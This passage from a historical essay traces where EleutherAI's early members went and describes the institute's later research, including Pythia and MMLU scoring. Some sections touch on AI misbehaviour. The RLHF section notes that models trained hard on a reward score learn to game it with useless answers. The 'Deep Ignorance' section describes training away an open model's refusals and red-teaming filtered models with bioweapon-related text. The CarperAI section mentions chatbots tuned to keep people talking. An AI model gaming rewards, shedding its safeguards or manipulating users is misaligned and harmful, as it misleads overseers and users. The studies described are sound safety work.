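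The fraction also depends on who counts as core. Louis Castricato and Katherine Crowson were both prominent on the server. Castricato left to start CarperAI, which builds open tools for training models on human feedback, and Crowson was among the image-model researchers who went to Stability AI. If both count as core and the rest of the table is right, the fraction becomes four out of seven. Castricato could go in either column. Alignment researchers developed training on human feedback, but Leahy thinks it makes a system seem friendly without changing what is underneath, so he probably wouldn't count it as safety work.

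A bigger weakness is that three of the four people in the table went to the same company, an alignment company that Leahy started with two people he knew from the server. In this reconstruction, "four out of five" mostly reflects the founding of that company rather than a tendency among people who had spent time on the server. The three moves are a real result, but they are closer to one shared decision than to three separate ones.

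The count also doesn't show that the server persuaded anyone. Leahy and Alfour were already worried about AI when they arrived, and Gao probably was too. In July 2020 Black thought that OpenAI had clearly overestimated the danger of GPT-2, and less than two years later he co-founded a company to work on alignment. He may have changed his mind on the server, or he may have thought all along that GPT-2 was harmless but its successors wouldn't be.

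In 2023, Clearer Thinking described EleutherAI as a way for people interested in machine learning to improve their skills and learn about alignment. The claim about skills is easier to defend. People who already feared advanced AI could learn to do useful work there. In 2019 Leahy was a student who had trained a poor copy of GPT-2 by himself. Three years later he had a company, investors and a staff drawn largely from people he had met on EleutherAI's Discord server. In his farewell he thanked EleutherAI for the skills and friendships that had made his next steps possible. Alfour also found his co-founders there.

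Purohit is the best example of someone the community persuaded. He had joined because he wanted GPT-3, and wrote a year later that he now focused on safety. He later helped train Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI designed for studying how language models learn, and then helped run the institute. He almost certainly wasn't one of Leahy's five.

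## Which members went to frontier labs or open-model companies, and who stayed?

In 2022, companies hired EleutherAI's members largely for what they had learned to build on the server. Ben Wang, who had trained a language model, went to OpenAI. Katherine Crowson and most of the others who worked on image models went to Stability AI. Stella Biderman had offers but turned them down and spent the summer working out how to keep EleutherAI going.

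### From GPT-J to GPT-4

Wang and Komatsuzaki had published GPT-J under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell a model without publishing the changes. Wang next worked on GPT-4, which OpenAI kept far more secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits him as "Attention architecture lead" in the group that worked on long texts, and lists him among the people who monitored the main training run.

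Plain attention compares each token with every token before it to bring in information from earlier words, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. GPT-J accepts up to 2,048 tokens, which requires about 2.1 million comparisons. At launch, GPT-4 accepted up to 32,768 tokens, which would require about 537 million. That is 256 times the work for 16 times the text, so someone has to find a method that needs less computation.

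OpenAI didn't explain how Wang's group did this. The company left the model's architecture, size, hardware and training data out of the report, citing competition and safety, but the references include GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

Wang's dates are uncertain. EleutherAI dates his move to the mid-2022 lull, but a third-party directory, LLMpeople's *Ben Wang*, lists him at OpenAI from 2021 to 2022, while he was still an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. The directory describes him as a former OpenAI researcher and also links him to Google's Gemini 1.5, but Ben Wang is a common name and the entry may combine two people. His current employer is unclear.

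Leo Gao appears twice in the GPT-4 credits, for work on pretraining data and for analysis of the model's risks. He had joined OpenAI to do alignment research, but it isn't surprising that the company also wanted the Pile's first author to help with data. The credits don't show how much time he spent on either.

Jason Phang probably followed them to OpenAI later, though the evidence is weaker than the GPT-4 credits. He was still a doctoral student and a research lead at EleutherAI when he wrote his biography for Underline's conference-talk page, *Jason Phang*. NYU Center for Data Science's *Member Profile* now lists him as an alumnus. LLMpeople's *Jason Phang*, last reviewed in March 2026, lists him as a research scientist at OpenAI and connects him with the system card for o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

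### Horace He's public work

Horace He kept publishing while he worked for companies. He became one of the main developers of PyTorch, the free software library that most AI researchers use to build neural networks. *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025), a farewell by PyTorch's co-creator Soumith Chintala, names him among the people who became "centrally important later". By then He was writing for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Nowrin's presentation *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* credits him with the post of the same name, one of the company's best known.

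*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's post for Thinking Machines, addresses a long-standing problem in which a language model can give different answers to the same question even when set to always choose the most likely next word. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different results.

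A language model's answer can depend on how busy the server is, because the server handles several users' requests together and the size of the group affects how the chip divides up its sums. Many engineers blamed the chip's many cores, which finish their work in an unpredictable order. He argued that this hardly ever happens when a model is answering questions. Adding the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group fixes the problem but slows the model somewhat.

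This is useful to anyone who wants to repeat an experiment, inside or outside a company, and the company made the explanation freely available. It is hard to tell from He's jobs alone whether his work was open.

### Stability AI and the image makers

EleutherAI wrote that Stability AI "scooped up" most of the people on its server who had experience with text-to-image models. The company let them publish their work, and Crowson kept collaborating with people at EleutherAI. One result was a model that enlarges images and fills in missing detail. EleutherAI's *Other Modalities* lists it as her work with Stability AI. But image research gradually moved off the server because the people doing it now had colleagues and chips elsewhere.

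Stability AI's best-known release was Stable Diffusion, an image model it published with research partners in 2022. In a statement to a US House committee, Stability AI (2023) said it was committed to releasing its models openly so that developers could adapt them and build applications. Users could then access the models through a hosted application. The company gave away the weights and hoped to earn money from hosting, since most people who want to generate images don't want to install a model themselves.

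It was hard to make enough money this way because anyone else could host the same model and charge less. In March 2024, The Decoder's *Stability AI loses key researchers and adds new API services* relayed a Forbes report that Robin Rombach, who had led the research behind Stable Diffusion, had left with other key researchers. As the headline suggests, the company was also selling more access through an API. It is unclear whether Crowson is still there.

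### CarperAI

Louis Castricato left to start CarperAI in the spring of 2022. He wanted to build an open equivalent of InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better, because nobody was making one. By the end of 2021, he had already finished a project on preference learning, which trains models on people's choices between possible answers, and he was outgrowing a single Discord channel.

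The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Then the developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A language model trained hard enough on the score alone will find answers that score well and are useless, which was Charlie Steiner's complaint about Maximum Dog. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

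$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, and the fraction is the new model's probability of giving that answer divided by the original model's. $\beta$ scales the penalty for the difference. Suppose an answer scores 2, the new model is 100 times more likely to give it than the original was, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46, which lowers the answer's score to 1.54.

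CarperAI's main release was trlX, free software for training models with human feedback. It also released OpenELM, which uses language models to propose changes to computer programs in a search for better ones. Within eight months, CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. It wanted every academic and industrial lab to be able to use human feedback. Free tools also make it easier to train chatbots to keep people talking, as the makers of the Eliza chatbot had done with the same method.

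Castricato later co-founded Synth Labs, another company that works on fitting models to people's preferences.

### Companies that sold EleutherAI's models

Anlatan adapted EleutherAI's models for fiction and sold subscriptions to them as NovelAI. It published at least one of these adaptations, the Japanese model Genji-JP, but customers could use its main storytelling version of GPT-J only through the service. Wes Brown, who worked on NovelAI's programming, says the company also wrote its own code for running the models.

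EleutherAI's choice of the Apache licence allowed all of this. Unlike some free software licences, it does not require anyone who distributes an altered version to publish the changes. Anlatan gave back mostly labour, such as Brown's help with the network for GPT-NeoX-20B.

Brown also designed and built the system behind goose.ai, a joint venture of Anlatan and CoreWeave that sold access to language models through an API. EleutherAI had called this kind of access theatre when companies claimed it was for safety. Anyone could download GPT-NeoX-20B a week after goose.ai began offering it, so the service had no need to justify its API on safety grounds. Customers who disliked the price or the rules could then run the same model at home or through another host, which OpenAI's customers couldn't do with GPT-3.

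### The people who stayed

According to EleutherAI's account, which Biderman presumably helped to write, she received offers from companies that trained language models but "didn't think it would be right for her to stop working on open source ...".

She thought people came to the server to be near research, so they would return only after the research did. She opened a channel for her own project on how models change during training. She persuaded Crowson to run an image project on the server and Aran Komatsuzaki, Wang's colleague on GPT-J, to run one on T5, Google's open language model. She also helped contributors find money to work on EleutherAI part-time.

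Much of the support for this revival came from Stability AI, which had hired away most of the image researchers. When the institute was announced in March 2023, The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* listed Stability AI among the funders, along with Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, Nat Friedman and the design company Canva. Several of these funders sold computing or hosted open models, so they had business reasons to want more open research. That doesn't make the research worse, but EleutherAI was never fully independent of "a handful of companies".

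Biderman became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner became head of alignment, and Shivanshu Purohit became head of engineering. According to EleutherAI, more than twenty regular contributors were by then working full-time on research. Colin Raffel, a computer scientist whom Biderman had met through BigScience, joined Leahy on the board. Biderman posted on EleutherAI's blog in June and July 2025, so she was still active there more than two years later.

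The institute kept the server public but changed what it asks of newcomers. In 2020 someone with no research experience could join and start scraping data. EleutherAI now asks people who come to learn about AI research to "primarily observe". This is better for researchers who need the channels for work, but probably less fun for newcomers. Beginners can instead join a five-week online programme each summer, in which experienced researchers supervise them. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 active members a month, from over 30 countries, and more than $1 million given to community projects.

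The institute also became more selective about training text. In June 2025 it released the first version of the Common Pile, a training dataset made only from openly licensed and public-domain text.

### Models for studying models

Once other groups were publishing models as large as GPT-3, EleutherAI could stop competing on size. It built some of its new models for people the big companies had neglected. The Polyglot project, for example, trained models specifically for Korean when nearly every model with over a billion parameters was in English, Chinese or dozens of languages at once.

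Pythia, Biderman's pet project for close to a year, is a set of language models for researchers studying how models learn. EleutherAI released it on 16 December 2022, with models ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. Hailey Schoelkopf and Purohit did much of the work. All the models in a series were trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published that order along with copies of each model saved at many stages of training, 154 per model in the finished set.

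Researchers can therefore compare a small model and a large one at the same stage of training and attribute the differences to size, because both were trained on exactly the same text. They can also follow one model through training and find out what text it had just processed when it learned something. Neither is possible when a developer publishes only the final weights.

One early use of Pythia was to study memorisation. Models sometimes repeat their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private. If models mostly memorised the text they were trained on last, developers could reduce the risk by putting sensitive documents first. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues found in their 2023 paper on Pythia that a passage's place in the training order made little difference to whether it was memorised, so this wouldn't work.

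Two papers cited the Pythia models within a week of their release, and a dozen people wrote in to say they were excited. The group had earlier offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, and had received "zero serious requests". Pythia probably drew more interest because it included models small enough for ordinary researchers to use, and because nobody had to ask for the copies.

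Another project began with the "logit lens", a method devised by nostalgebraist, the sceptic about scaling. It converts the numbers inside a model after each layer into a guess at the next word, as if that layer were the last. This shows roughly where the model's answer settles. It works badly on some models because their early layers arrange these numbers differently from the last layer. In 2022 nostalgebraist, Biderman and Igor Ostrovsky devised the "tuned lens", which first trains a small translator for every layer. Ostrovsky then started a company and the others were busy, so the work stopped until Nora Belrose resumed it.

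EleutherAI also learned how much a model's test score could depend on the scoring method. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. A tester can check which letter the model gives the highest probability, or which full answer. In EleutherAI's tests, switching from letters to full answers raised the score about as much as a 26-fold increase in model size, from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion. Anyone comparing published scores without knowing the method could mistake a change in scoring for a much larger model. By the group's own account, its testing toolkit later became the standard one for open models, and a shared toolkit at least keeps the scoring consistent.

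### Safety for models that anyone can alter

Belrose defended this combination of open models and safety research more directly than anyone else there. In her statement for the second retrospective, she named two objections alignment researchers have to open models: publication may bring very powerful AI sooner, and it may put AI into the wrong hands. She didn't explain why she disagreed, but she cited her own research, which used EleutherAI's computers and volunteers and which she "definitely couldn't have done otherwise".

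Her experience answers neither objection, though it is a real benefit to weigh against them. The institute later worked on the second one.

Companies usually make a model safer after its main training by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. This works poorly on an open model because the dangerous knowledge is still there, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, often in a few dozen small steps. In "Deep Ignorance", a study published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper, Biderman and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tried to keep a model from learning that knowledge.

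The researchers focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first flagged training documents that contained suspicious terms, which took little compute, and then used a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered, and compared them. The models trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

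The researchers then attacked their own filtered models by retraining them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By their measure, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by existing methods.

This is good evidence that filtering makes misuse more expensive, but 300 million tokens is well under a thousandth of such a model's training data, and a richer attacker could use more. The models were small by 2025 standards, and the tests used questions about related biology as a stand-in for the ability to build a weapon. The researchers also found that a filtered model can still use the missing information if somebody puts it into the prompt or gives the model a search tool that can find it.

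Filtering had failed EleutherAI once before, in a way, when Yannic Kilcher retrained GPT-J on the kind of 4chan posts the group had kept out of the Pile. Technical knowledge is probably harder to add back than abusive language, because a model already fluent in English needs few examples to become abusive but must learn a lot of biology before it can help someone poison people.

"Deep Ignorance" helps with Belrose's second objection but not the first, because a model that knows no dangerous biology can still help other developers build better models sooner.

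### Where the early members went

Some of these people fit more than one category, so the table lists a main destination and, where it applies, a second one. It includes the people who moved into safety work. The last column gives only the views they are known to have held by the end of 2021.

| Person | Main destination | Could also count as | Known view by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Safety work (Conjecture, ControlAI) | | Worried about advanced AI |
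| Sid Black | Safety work (Conjecture) | | Thought OpenAI had overestimated GPT-2's danger |
| Gabriel Alfour | Safety work (Conjecture) | | Worried after using GPT-3, by a later account |
| Leo Gao | Safety work (OpenAI) | Frontier lab | Worried about advanced AI |
| Ben Wang | Frontier lab (OpenAI) | | None recorded |
| Jason Phang | Frontier lab (OpenAI, by a directory's account) | EleutherAI, earlier | Liked the speed of the work |
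| Katherine Crowson | Open-model company (Stability AI) | EleutherAI | None recorded |
| Louis Castricato | Open-model company (CarperAI) | Safety work, if human feedback counts | None recorded |
| Wes Brown | Company built on open models (Anlatan) | | None recorded; later "a big believer in open models" |
| Stella Biderman | EleutherAI | Safety work | Liked the group's boldness |
| Curtis Huebner | EleutherAI | Safety work | None recorded |
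| Shivanshu Purohit | EleutherAI | Safety work | Newly focused on safety |
| Horace He | Other (PyTorch at Meta, Thinking Machines) | Frontier lab | Liked pushing research forward |
| Phil Wang | Other (open-source programming) | EleutherAI, earlier | None recorded |
| Aran Komatsuzaki | Other (independent projects) | EleutherAI | None recorded |

OpenBioML, a community of AI researchers and biologists, grew out of Phil Wang's AlphaFold2 project with Eric Alcaide and is Wang's main legacy in these records. Komatsuzaki started a smaller group to collect data for work based on Minerva, Google's mathematics model.

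Members who worried about AI tended to go into safety work. Of the four recorded as worried by the end of 2021, three did, and the fourth, Purohit, helped to run an institute that does some. But the sample is very small, and the evidence for Alfour's worry is a biography written in 2025, when he was already known for it. Silence about safety in 2021 evidently meant little, since the other eleven went to every kind of destination and one of them, Black, co-founded an alignment company.

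Members' views about openness hardly predict where they went, because nearly everyone on the server favored it. Gao still went to OpenAI, and Leahy still founded a company that kept its results private by default. Members' earlier work is a better guide. Image researchers went to an image company, and Wang, who could train a large language model, went to a company that was training a larger one. That pattern partly reflects who was hiring, since Stability AI wanted image researchers in 2022 and few other companies paid them to make open models.

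The table also leaves out most of the server. Directories like LLMpeople list people who worked on famous models, and EleutherAI's own accounts of who left mostly cover those who joined or started a named organization. Laurence Golding, the web developer who processed data, and Janko Prester, the interface designer, may have gone back to their ordinary work, which no one would have announced. Eric Hallahan, who ran the website, is not in the lists of departures or among the institute's three leaders.
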